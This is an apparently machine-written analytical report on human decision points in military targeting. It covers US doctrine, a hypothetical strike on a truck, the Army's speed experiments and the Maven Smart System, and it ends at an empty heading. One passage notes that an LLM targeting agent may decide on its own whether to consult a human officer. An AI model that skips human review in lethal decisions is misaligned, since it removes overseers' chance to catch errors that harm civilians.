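# Human Decision Points in Automated Kill Chains

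## The steps of an attack and the decisions people make in them

A kill chain is the sequence of steps in a military attack, from detecting a target to assessing the strike. Armed forces use the term for attacks as different as firing a missile at a ship and dropping a bomb on a bunker, mostly when discussing how to complete the steps faster or interrupt an enemy's attack. Until recently, people did the work at nearly every step. An analyst studied the photographs, a lawyer read the file, a planner matched a weapon to the target, a commander gave the order, and a pilot checked the target again before releasing a weapon.

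Software now does part of this work. Much of it is decision-support software, which sorts data and recommends targets or actions but does not order attacks. Other software steers the weapon after launch. As machines take over the middle steps of the chain, people often keep one approval near the end or write rules in advance for the system to apply. To assess such an arrangement, one can ask which judgments people used to make, which of those no one makes now, and what errors any remaining approval can catch.

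Decision points are the places in a kill chain where a named person can change or stop what happens next. The fullest public account of a chain with people still in it comes from the United States. Its main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual on targeting for operations that combine several armed services. Commanders must follow it unless they judge the circumstances exceptional. The edition is eight years old, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same planning cycle and attack steps. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) is more detailed, but its distribution is restricted, so outsiders cannot check how staffs apply the steps minute by minute.

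### Six steps from detection to damage report

US forces call the sequence F2T2EA, for find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

In the find step, sensor operators and analysts detect something that may be worth attacking, and the staff sort it. If it needs an attack soon, it moves on to the next step. It may instead be a target that can wait, or one whose planned attack someone now confirms. If nobody can tell what it is, the operators keep the sensors on it. If it is not a target, the staff discard it or enter it on the no-strike list, which records what the law or the force's own rules protect from attack.

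Fixing means establishing exactly where a possible target is and confirming what it is. Analysts turn more sensors on it and combine the reports until they have positive identification, which rests on observed characteristics such as its appearance or electronic emissions. They also estimate how long the target will stay exposed, which determines how quickly the later steps must happen. Tracking means following the target until the attack has had its effect. If the sensors lose it, the staff will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

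People make most of the decisions in the target step. Operations staff validate the target by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's orders on when it may use weapons. They also check that friendly forces are clear, work out weapon options, estimate the harm to civilians and make a recommendation to whoever has the power to approve it. In the engage step, the approval becomes an order, which the attacking unit has to receive and understand. Checks on the target's identity continue during the engagement in case something at the scene changes. Assessment begins with a first look at the damage. Staff do not normally recommend another strike based on that first look, but they may get authority for one after a confirmed miss.

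The steps can overlap. An aircraft that carries both a sensor and a weapon can carry out the first five more or less alone, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". So short chains with few people in them existed before the current wave of automation, and US forces have spent years trying to shorten the longer ones.

### Planned attacks and sudden ones

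F2T2EA runs inside a slower, six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle. The commander first sets objectives and guidance. Staff then study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, pick out the parts worth attacking and build a file on each until the target can go onto a list. Next they match weapons or other means to each target's weak points and estimate the effects. The commander approves, changes or rejects a ranked list, and planners assign forces to the targets. In the fifth phase, which includes F2T2EA, units plan and carry out the missions. The last phase, combat assessment, feeds the results into the next cycle.

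The US Army divides the work into four functions: decide, detect, deliver and assess. In an older Army manual, *FM 6-20-10*, the commander and staff first decide which targets they must find and attack, and whether to use artillery, ground manoeuvre, jamming or something else. Then they look for those targets, attack them and assess the result. People therefore decide what kinds of thing are worth attacking before any sensor starts searching. Army staffs also learn the joint version, which is in an appendix to a later manual, *ATP 3-60*.

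Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much warning the staff have. In deliberate targeting, staff plan attacks in advance from a target list. Some of these attacks have a set time. Others are on call, meaning that the plan is ready and the force is waiting for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some of these are unexpected, while others were already on the list but had not been selected for that day.

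The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but acknowledge that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail. The intelligence must be sufficient to meet the attack's operational and legal requirements, and whoever judges this under time pressure has considerable discretion. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class, the Joint Chiefs advise doing "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance", so a commander who follows this advice makes part of the decision before anyone has seen the target.

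### A suspected missile truck in a chain of people

In a hypothetical attack, the target is a heavy truck that may be carrying missiles. Mobile launchers are the standard example of a target that a force knows exists but cannot locate, so the chain starts weeks before anyone sees the truck.

An intelligence analyst on the joint commander's staff has satellite images of a missile brigade's depot, some intercepted radio traffic and an old file on the brigade. She nominates the brigade's launch vehicles for development as targets. She could instead leave them out or wait for better intelligence. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports the Pentagon's admission that careless work at this stage can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

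Vetting follows if the commander asks for it. Agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the CIA check whether the vehicles are what the analyst thinks they are and whether they might also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything because that would overload the agencies. Their instruction on how to develop targets, *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), introduced a defined timeframe for expedited vetting. The agencies may know more about the brigade than anyone else involved, but they can only inform the commander of the risk and have no authority to stop the attack. Vetting is therefore not strictly a decision point, though a commander who reads a doubtful answer may well drop the target.

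A validation board can reject the launchers as targets, or accept them with restrictions such as a ban on cluster munitions. Its members have the file, the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement and a military lawyer's advice. Suppose they accept the launchers, and the joint force commander also declares them time-sensitive targets, which only that commander may do. The commander then accepts a higher risk in order to attack quickly.

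Three weeks later, a drone crew sees a long covered truck leave the depot. They lose it for two minutes when it passes under a motorway bridge, then see a long covered truck parked beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. The crew and the analysts watching the video with them are responsible for identifying it. They have the video and a radio intercept that places a launch crew somewhere in the district. If they withhold positive identification, the chain stops until they get a better look. This time they give it. Operations staff then validate this truck as a target, because the earlier board approved a type of vehicle belonging to a brigade and had never seen this one. They can also reject it.

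A weaponeer, the specialist who matches munitions to targets, enters the truck's size and construction, the aircraft's altitude and the weapon's angle of fall into a model that estimates the probability of damage. He can recommend a smaller bomb or report that no available weapon will work. His estimate holds only for one weapon against one target under one set of conditions, and small changes in those conditions can make it wrong.

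Someone certified in the method then prepares the collateral damage estimate, the forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Fragments would reach the warehouse, but the forecast comes out low because a three-year-old record lists the building as an army store. The civil affairs officer, whose job includes advising on the protection of civilians, works in another office and has heard that a relief agency took over the building last spring. The estimator cannot forbid the strike, but a high enough estimate would take the decision away from the local commander, because strikes that exceed the theatre's limits go to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

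The force decides which level of command holds engagement authority, the power to order that particular attack, and can change it. In the campaign against Islamic State, the head of US Central Command at first decided how much risk to accept in any strike that might cause civilian casualties. The coalition then passed that power down to the task force commander or his deputy, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement*. In the truck's case, the commander gets a short brief containing an image, the identification, two weapon options, the damage estimate and the minutes remaining. He can refuse, choose the other weapon, or wait for the truck to leave town, but he approves the attack.

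The pilot has the order and a view through the aircraft's targeting camera. She has heard nothing about the intercept or the relief agency. If people were unloading sacks from the truck, she could abort, but the warehouse doors are shut and the yard is empty, so she releases the bomb. Afterwards, analysts study the video. The truck burned, but there was no larger explosion, which a loaded missile would probably have caused. They can choose not to record a launcher as destroyed, and they can advise against a second strike. If they do record one, the next day's planners will think the enemy has one fewer launcher than it does.

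Nobody here broke a rule, but the attack may still have damaged a relief store and set an empty lorry on fire. The headquarters already held the facts that pointed to this outcome before the bomb fell.

### Five judgments that join the links

The missing element was a judgment that combines information from several links of the chain. Five such judgments are important enough that the later sections use them to assess every system. No US manual lists them together. The order used here comes from reading the doctrine alongside the law on precautions in attack.

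1. Are these reports about the same object? The truck that left the depot, the truck beside the warehouse and the launch crew on the radio may be one thing or three. Doctrine assigns this work to the analysts who correlate and fuse sensor data in the fix step. Every later check takes their answer for granted.

2. Is the record still true? The warehouse entry was correct when someone wrote it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staff to keep no-strike lists up to date, to recheck planned targets during execution and to hear the intelligence agencies again if "considerable time" has passed since validation, a phrase to which they attach no number of days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), an instruction on no-strike lists and damage estimates, has one heading for verifying the list and another for changes in a protected object's status.

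3. Is the object a lawful target on everything known? In law an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The drone crew could recognise a truck and the lawyer knew the rules, but only the civil affairs officer knew about the neighbours. "Everything known" has to mean known to the force as a whole.

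4. Is the expected civilian harm acceptable? The damage estimate is one input to this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding by a "mechanistic or numeric process" alone, since the commander has to weigh the forecast against the military gain.

5. Is the attack still worth making after what earlier ones achieved? If last night's raid destroyed the brigade's missiles, a launch truck matters much less. Only someone who knows the results of earlier strikes can tell, and those results can take days, weeks or months to come in. A fast campaign can easily outrun them.

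People disagree about whether numbers help in decisions about civilian harm. American commanders used to have a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which they had to ask a superior. The Pentagon dropped it from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, argued in Defense Daily that the number, or something like it, was needed to force a conversation about what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon said its estimation method is rigorous and regularly updated. Both sides could be right, since staff can produce a rigorous forecast without discussing whether the forecast harm is tolerable. A cut-off can also end that discussion early if staff treat any figure below it as permission.

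People can connect the steps of an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint an account from Afghanistan in 2003, where a task force used intercepts, informants and imagery to learn one target's habits. Civil affairs teams told civilians by radio to stay away. On the night of 16 September, the staff ran a damage estimate for the spot outside a remote village where the target had appeared, then cleared a gunship to fire, which killed eight fighters. Later intelligence that the enemy had been told to move in groups of two to five informed the judgment of whether the attack had worked. Officers wrote the account for an artillery journal, so it describes the success as participants saw it. The attack also involved only one target, and a target such as a truck by a warehouse leaves no time for that kind of preparation.

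In a larger force, the joint targeting coordination board should do this joining. The staff sections and the component commands meet there, and its model agenda starts with what the last 24 hours achieved and ends with approval of the next target list. In the longest exercise of the Joint Targeting School's ten-day course, which takes seven hours, students prepare a briefing for such a board. But the board deals with future operations and leaves the current battle to the operations staff, so a dynamic target does not normally come before it.

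### The law on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack

The five questions also have a basis in treaty law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The questions about matching reports, old records and lawful status fall under that duty, since nobody can verify an object without knowing which reports concern it, and an old record is weak evidence of what the object is now. They must also choose means and methods of attack that avoid civilian harm or at least keep it as low as is feasible. Finally, they must refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That judgment depends partly on the results of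 earlier strikes, which change how much advantage is left to gain.

Article 57 still applies after the order to attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty falls only on people who have the authority and practical possibility to do so, which roughly means people at decision points. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though the Pentagon accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

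On a natural reading, the word "plan" also covers the analyst and the weaponeer, who help to plan the strike on the truck but don't order it. The treaty's drafters had human planners in mind, so they had no reason to settle who is responsible for the planners' share of the work when a program drafts the plan and one officer accepts it.

### Approvals, loops and agents

An approval is a decision point where a person accepts or refuses an option that others, or a machine, prepared. It can contain an integrating judgment, and a good commander with time to spare will often make one, but that judgment is limited by the information that reaches the approver. Targeting staff condense thick folders into short briefs because commanders cannot read the folders. The commander in the truck case could have caught a strike in the wrong town, an oversized bomb or a damage estimate above his limit. He could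 have learned that the warehouse record was three years old only by asking, and only if there was time and someone who knew the answer was still on the line.

People can also make an integrating judgment at a step where nobody approves anything. If the civil affairs officer had telephoned the estimator, they would have corrected the record and probably the strike, though neither had authority over it. A reorganisation that replaced both of them with a database but kept the commander's approval would appear on a chart to have preserved the human decision. People staffed every link of the invented chain and it still went wrong, so staffing doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it does create many points where people can check what they know against what others know.

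The usual terms for human control do not capture this difference. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot attack until that person orders or approves it. A person is *on the loop* when the system will attack unless a supervisor steps in to stop it. People are *out of the loop* when the system, once switched on, selects and attacks targets with no one able to intervene. For the truck, these would be a missile that launches only if the commander orders or approves it, a missile that launches after thirty seconds unless he objects, and a missile that he sent into the district an hour ago to look for launchers. The terms sort systems by when a person can act in the last steps of the chain. They do not cover who matched the reports or checked the warehouse, and a person can be fully in the loop while deciding only whether to approve the attack. People also make decisions when they are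 "out of the loop", since someone chose the district, the hour and the description of a launcher.

With agents, the points at which people take part are no longer fixed. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools that let it, for example, search a database, run a calculation or send a message. It plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, and decides when to ask a person. The designers of an ordinary decision-support system fix the order of its steps, so an inspector can identify where a human looks at the result. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step. An agent asked to prepare strike options on the truck might match the video to the intercept, look up the warehouse and run the weapon and damage models. It might then send the options straight to the commander, or first send a question to the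 civil affairs officer. Unless the designers have built in a compulsory stop at that point, the model determines whether to consult her.

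## Connecting sensors to weapons: US tests of faster kill chains

In the truck case, one officer knew something that could have stopped the strike, but the people preparing it never learned of it. Since 2019 the Pentagon has been trying to link its sensors, headquarters and weapons so that information moves between them faster, an effort now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the armed services, "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and "combined", which the Pentagon added in 2023, to allies. Under the plan, forces collect data from many sensors ("sense"), combine the data to work out what is there and what they could do about it ("make sense"), and send an order to a unit able to carry it out ("act").

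A fixed chain connects particular sensors, headquarters and weapons. An artillery battery gets its targets from its own headquarters, which gets its pictures from its own drones, and if the drones are grounded the battery has to wait. In a network, which officers often call a kill web, a satellite, a ship's radar and an infantry patrol can all feed the same pool of data, and software looks for a suitable weapon in range, whichever service owns it. A network is harder to break because another sensor or weapon can replace a lost one. It is also harder to identify everyone who handles a target, because the route changes from target to target, and whether a given officer sees a particular target depends on how engineers have set the permissions and alerts.

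The early slogan was "every sensor to every shooter". General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, which develops the Army's new weapons, was already cautious about it in Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, because he expected enemy jamming and narrow bandwidth to prevent anything so broad. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, reports that a senior Air Force official called the idea largely unrealistic and unhelpful.

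CJADC2 is a concept rather than a single machine or contract, though the Pentagon asked for more than $1.4 billion for related work in fiscal year 2025. After about five years, auditors still found no framework for guiding that spending or measuring progress. Officials at several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations, could not explain how their own projects fitted in. However, a requirements document from October 2024 had listed twelve functions for the linked systems, including generating courses of action, selecting the best ones and managing authorities such as the rules of engagement. The plan therefore covers staff work as well as passing messages. In spring 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, its main AI targeting software, a formal programme. According to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for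 CJADC2* (2026), the Maven directive put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of CJADC2.

### Project Convergence and the 20-second claim

The best-known figure for a faster kill chain comes from Project Convergence, a series of Army experiments that began at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in 2020. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement. Satellites in low orbit photographed the range and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets. The targets appeared on a shared digital map. Another program, FIRESTORM, recommended a long-range cannon based on terrain, distance and available weapons. Operators accepted the recommendation, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away.

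Army officials said that such methods had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the network and the number of relays. They measured from the collection of sensor data to the order to a weapon. Before the exercise, Murray had also claimed "less than 20 seconds", but he measured from detection to the guns opening fire. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes a demonstration in which the process up to firing took less than a minute. In the most careful account, from Fox News, developers spoke of "as much as 20 minutes" falling to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". The 20-second figure is therefore a best result, and none of these accounts gives an average or the number of runs.

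The targets were mock-ups of air defence systems, tanks and the like. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts*, the demonstrations used a set format of two sensors, two shooters and two targets. The software had to find and classify the objects, but everybody knew that hostile vehicles were on the range, and the Army had prepared the algorithms with more than 3.5 million images of opposing and friendly vehicles. Of the five integrating judgments, the demonstrations seriously exercised only the matching of reports to one object, and they included no old records to question and no neighbours to ask about.

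Even so, much went wrong. C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* describes a glide munition that missed because a drone lost its network connection, and a shell that landed accurately but didn't explode. Passing satellite data to weapons had taken weeks of coding, and officials admitted that the AI was still brittle. Roque, who watched the tests for Janes, judged in *Lessons learned* that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its 20-second goal, though the misfires raised the question of whether the network was a single point of failure.

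The 2020 chain was a prototype, and how long it took is now mainly of historical interest. Later rounds aimed for breadth. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who had led the 2020 tests, said in The American Legion's *Creating a ‘kill web’* that in one round a data bridge from the Missile Defense Agency let an Army sensor pass data to a shooter in every service. The 2024 and 2025 events tested a shared map on which a user clicks a dot to see drone footage and other data about that object, according to NTSA's *Army experiment brings military closer to joint all-domain command, control goal*.

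By 2026 the published results were narrower than in 2020 and probably more useful. In March, at the Army's Ivy Sting 5 exercise in Colorado, special forces passed targeting data across three networks, from a commercial network through an Army division to a Marine Corps launcher. The long-range shots were simulated. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (DVIDS, 2026), a Marine Corps account, reports time savings of up to 80% in airspace deconfliction, which keeps aircraft out of a rocket's path, but does not give a time for the whole chain.

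### Scarlet Dragon and the search for targets

Scarlet Dragon is an exercise run by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. It started in 2020 as a table-top exercise and grew to include live firing at practice targets. It began with the search for targets, while the Yuma tests concentrated on what happens after a sensor has found something. The 2021 exercise covered ranges from Virginia to Georgia, with thousands of potential targets spread over about 7,200 square kilometres, according to Defense One (2021). Colonel Molly Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In ‘Scarlet Dragon’* (2021) that the slowest parts of the kill chain tend to be in sensing.

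Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, told an audience that in a 2021 test, software working alone scored 44% and human analysts about 85%, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. When the software showed analysts where to look, they scored over 95%, and the time fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour. Those times covered searching the imagery and checking the software's finds, before anyone decided on an attack. So the 20 seconds claimed at Yuma largely excluded this wide search, which took about an hour even with AI.

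The result is good evidence for giving analysts software that shows them where to look. It also shows why the analysts are still needed, since the software alone did far worse than they did. The score doesn't measure what analysts may miss when they stop searching the whole area themselves. O'Callaghan said that an analyst no longer looks through 700 square kilometres of imagery, which means that nobody has looked at the parts the software passed over. An analyst who learns a district by searching it may notice that a depot has turned into something else.

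The corps then tried to process more targets. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the development exercises. She reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders now hope for a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Spread evenly over 20 people, that would allow 72 seconds for each decision. According to GAO, the corps's targeting team processed 55 targets a day in a real operation, and officials thought AI could raise this to 5,000. Around the clock, the rate would go from one target every 26 minutes to one every 17 seconds.

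Probasco also found operators switching algorithms off when they noticed accuracy dropping. This decision point came well before any approval, and using it required enough time and enough exposure to the raw material to notice the drop.

The exercises continued in December 2025, when crews loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while it received target data through Maven (St Clair, 2025, *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*). St Clair reports no sensor-to-shooter time either.

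### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE) connect headquarters to each other more than they connect sensors to weapons. Northern Command ran the early rounds from 2020. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later took over and has held one roughly every 90 days, on working networks with live data. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), the eighth, in December 2023, focused on global integration and joint fires, meaning attacks that several services carry out together, and the office used it to deliver a first usable version of CJADC2.

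Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told GAO that methods from one GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This is the command's own figure, and it does not measure how long each target took or how many of the additional targets were sound. Connecting supply data to operational plans had a clearer benefit. Planners used to gather supply information separately and combine it with the plans in slides. After the office joined the two data systems, commanders could see fuel or ammunition problems while still choosing between plans, which improved a decision that depends on several offices.

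The thirteenth round took place in April 2025 alongside that year's Project Convergence. It tested equipment for moving data over weak or broken connections, and some of that equipment stayed in the Pacific for real use. Staff also used generative AI tools from outside companies in intelligence, fires and logistics work. A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop who had made the tools or what staff used them for (*CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom*, 2025).

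### Where the minutes went

Part of the delay came from passing satellite images through intelligence agencies before the Army saw them, so Scarlet Dragon tried sending them straight from commercial satellites to terminals in the field. Getting the same picture sooner doesn't take away anyone's chance to object, but removing the picture can. The Economist reported that Scarlet Dragon had saved time by having satellites send compact, machine-readable estimates of a target's position instead of detailed pictures for people. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022), from a Canadian peace research institute, treats this as a further step away from human control. The criticism is fair if nobody sees the picture before the strike, though someone could still call it up when there is doubt.

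Copying data by hand also took time. In many operations centres, analysts read data on one screen and retype it on another, which the military calls "swivel chair" work. Automating this saves time and reduces errors. At Yuma, Murray's team had expected to do some of it by hand but found that the machines could pass the data directly. Solsbury's examples of tasks AI should take over were cutting, pasting and checking who was on an email. But GAO describes swivel-chair analysts as assessing the data while they package it, so if software takes over the packaging, somebody has to notice that the assessment is no longer being done.

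Queues between headquarters took far longer than either. For the most sensitive targets, approval from the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president could take days or weeks, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill of Central Command in Defense One's *CENTCOM Exercise Aims To Speed Up the Pace of War* (2023). Staff sent slides with a hundred or more top-secret photographs and then lost track of which version was current. In the Scarlet Dragon Oasis exercise of 2023, the command gave everyone from the analyst to the defence secretary the same live data. Everyone who could refuse a strike stayed in the process, and the last of them could see, for instance, that civilians had walked up to the target after the analysts first spotted it. Solsbury also expected contradictory information to surface more easily.

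At Yuma the Army dealt with the queue differently, sending coordinates to the weapon without passing them through higher headquarters, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army’s Project Convergence 2020 Is the Future of War*. That is sensible for a mock tank in the desert, but for the truck beside the warehouse it would cut out offices whose staff might have known who the neighbours were. A comparison based only on minutes saved would not distinguish the Yuma shortcut from the Oasis screen.

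Matching weapons to targets mixes clerical work and judgment in the same way. FIRESTORM compares every weapon in range faster than a person can, and it prevents two batteries from firing at the same target, which operators otherwise sort out by telephone. Most of these calls are probably routine, but they let a second person hear the target described and object if it sounds wrong. A weaponeer can also say that no available weapon is suitable, whereas a program that ranks the available weapons will always put one first unless its designers allow it to return "none".

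Once the other steps are automated, most of the remaining time is the commander's deliberation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a kill chain takes 20 minutes, including two for approval, and automation cuts everything else to 20 seconds. Approval then rises from 10% of the total time to about 86%. An approver who rushes and halves the thinking time now shortens the chain by 43% instead of 5%, and a three-minute call to the civil affairs officer more than doubles the chain's length instead of adding 15%.

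Approvers can come under pressure to hurry without anyone ordering it, because any review of the chain for delays will find that human approval is the one large delay left. FIRESTORM's recommendations appeared on screen in a moment, and operators could approve one with a few clicks. Gizzi, McDonnell and Garcia, who have all worked with the US Navy's command-and-control programme office, argue in *The Decision Advantage* that a faster tempo will require "minimizing the number of human-in-the-loop decision command nodes".

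### Why armed forces want the speed

A missile launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes will escape a kill chain that takes 20 minutes, no matter how good the judgment involved, and it will fire again, possibly on civilians. Murray said that tens of minutes had probably been acceptable against an enemy like Iraq but would not be against Russia or China.

The number of targets matters as much as their movement. CJADC2 grew out of a worry that most units lacked the data to identify and act on many targets quickly. A cell that handles targets one at a time, at 20 minutes each, gets through three an hour. An invading force can present hundreds of vehicles in that hour, and those the defenders don't reach keep advancing. Coffman added that better matching of weapons to targets would save ammunition and let front-line soldiers stay hidden while other units fire.

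Opponents are speeding up too. Gizzi and colleagues note that faster, longer-ranged and better-connected weapons leave a defender less time to decide. A 2026 essay in The Space Review describes Iran's precision strikes as dependent on Chinese satellites for timing and position, so a country does not need its own satellite constellation to build a fast kill chain. The slower side may lose its launchers before using them. Coffman described the aim as firing on the enemy first.

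Faster machinery can also give people more time to decide. If a target will stay in view for 20 minutes, a kill chain that takes all 20 leaves no time to resolve doubts, but if every step except the commander's decision takes a total of 20 seconds, the commander has more than 19 minutes to ask for another look or call someone. This is the best answer to the worry that faster kill chains leave too little time for human approval, and the Oasis exercise shows how it might work.

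A faster kill chain gives the approver more time to decide only if headquarters doesn't use the saved minutes for the next target, and hopes of a thousand decisions an hour suggest that it will. Speed also matters less for some targets. When a battery is firing, its identity is fairly plain and each minute of waiting can cost lives. A strike on a building can usually wait for a telephone call because the building won't move, and whether the records about it are still accurate matters far more than saving seconds.

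## Maven Smart System: from detection to strike option on one screen

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, puts most of the kill chain on a single map. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to have AI pick out objects in drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests by its employees, and Palantir took over the main role. People use the name Maven for both the detection models, which find vehicles or buildings in images, and the Maven Smart System, the software in which users see those detections and act on them. The models have come largely from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system and draws partly on unpublished Palantir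 documents.

### From sensor feeds to a strike order

The chain starts with data, which Central Command's version of Maven drew from 179 sources in 2024. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) lists satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports among them. Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected at terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that they spent 97% of their time getting data together and about 3% analysing it. On those rough figures, an analyst spent less than two minutes of each hour on analysis. If software does all the gathering, she can spend the full hour analysing one target. If headquarters sends her 33 targets an hour instead, she has no more time to analyse each one than before.

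Computer-vision models then mark possible targets in images and live video with yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts are supposed to check these labels, but they could not search all the imagery unaided. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The quality of the labels depends on the place and the weather. In her book on the project, the journalist Katrina Manson put the accuracy of the first models below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can also get worse when conditions change. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed this as the weather shifted and had the developers adjust the algorithm.

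A correct detection can still lead to a bad strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to decide whether the men inside were fighters, presumably within moments of learning that the vehicle existed.

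The user selects a detection on the screen to move it further along the chain. In the Army's exercises, staff then narrow the possible targets to those that are lawful and valid, and rank them. The Pentagon's public demonstrations show little of this filtering, but that is weak evidence about practice, since validation is mostly human work and software demonstrations naturally focus on the software. Still, the user must look up who owns a building before making a detection a target only if the designers or the unit's own procedures require it.

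A recommendation program then proposes and ranks units that could attack. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, among other things. In the Pentagon's demonstration of March 2026, the weapon was a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle, according to a press report that Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Time, distance and fuel measure how easily a unit can reach the target, not who is near it. According to CSIS, decision-makers also need to know where civilians are, and Maven brings this information into the same interface. A damage estimate may well enter the workflow at this point, but if it doesn't appear beside the ranking, an officer in a hurry will probably choose by speed.

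Maven passes the strike request up the chain of command, and a commander with engagement authority approves or refuses it under the Army's existing rules. The approver's formal power is unchanged, but information now reaches the approver differently, because Maven adjusts the data and the display to each user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets, and it let NATO members join an exercise in 2023. It also means that someone's settings determine whether the civil affairs officer in the truck case would see the truck on her map.

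After the strike, users watch the results on the same feeds and can store damage assessments in the system. This could be a large improvement on waiting weeks for another office to send results. Planners would have last night's results next to tonight's targets if analysts had finished the assessments by then.

### The people who moved detections between systems

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the March demonstration at a Palantir conference. He said that this work used to take hours and "about eight or nine systems", with people "literally moving detections left and right". By September he was putting the number of replaced systems at "six, eight, ten", so the count is approximate. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, some analysts in the older arrangement studied drone feeds, satellite images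 and maps. Others worked out which weapons were available, which aircraft could deliver them and whether tankers had to take off to refuel those aircraft. Meanwhile, F-16 pilots could circle for hours, waiting for an order to release weapons.

A person who copied a detection from one system to another had to look at it. She might notice the date on a record, coordinates on the wrong side of a road, or a building listed as a barracks in one database and a clinic in another. A tanker planner with no opinion about the target might remember that his section had cancelled a mission to the same place the week before because the site was empty. Checking the strike was not part of these people's job descriptions, and few of them could have refused it, but they could telephone someone or hold the file until they had an answer. An analyst with no authority over a strike could therefore delay it for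 an hour, which was often long enough to find out who owned a warehouse.

The people in the manual process also made mistakes. Probasco describes that process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error, from collecting the data to granting permission. A tired person retyping coordinates will sometimes swap two digits. A single shared record removes that danger, but it also removes the second reading, so if the first entry is wrong, every later user sees the same error and their agreement adds no evidence. Neither Stanley nor CSIS counts the errors that people introduced or caught in the manual process, so nobody can tell from public evidence whether removing the handovers made strikes safer or more dangerous overall.

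Copying data from one person's system to another's took hours and produced a second opinion only by accident. A headquarters that uses Maven could get one faster by sending every proposed strike on a building to one person in another office, with the date of each underlying record shown. The software's design allows this, but a commander would have to accept a delay of a few minutes per building.

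### Twenty people, a thousand decisions and 72 seconds

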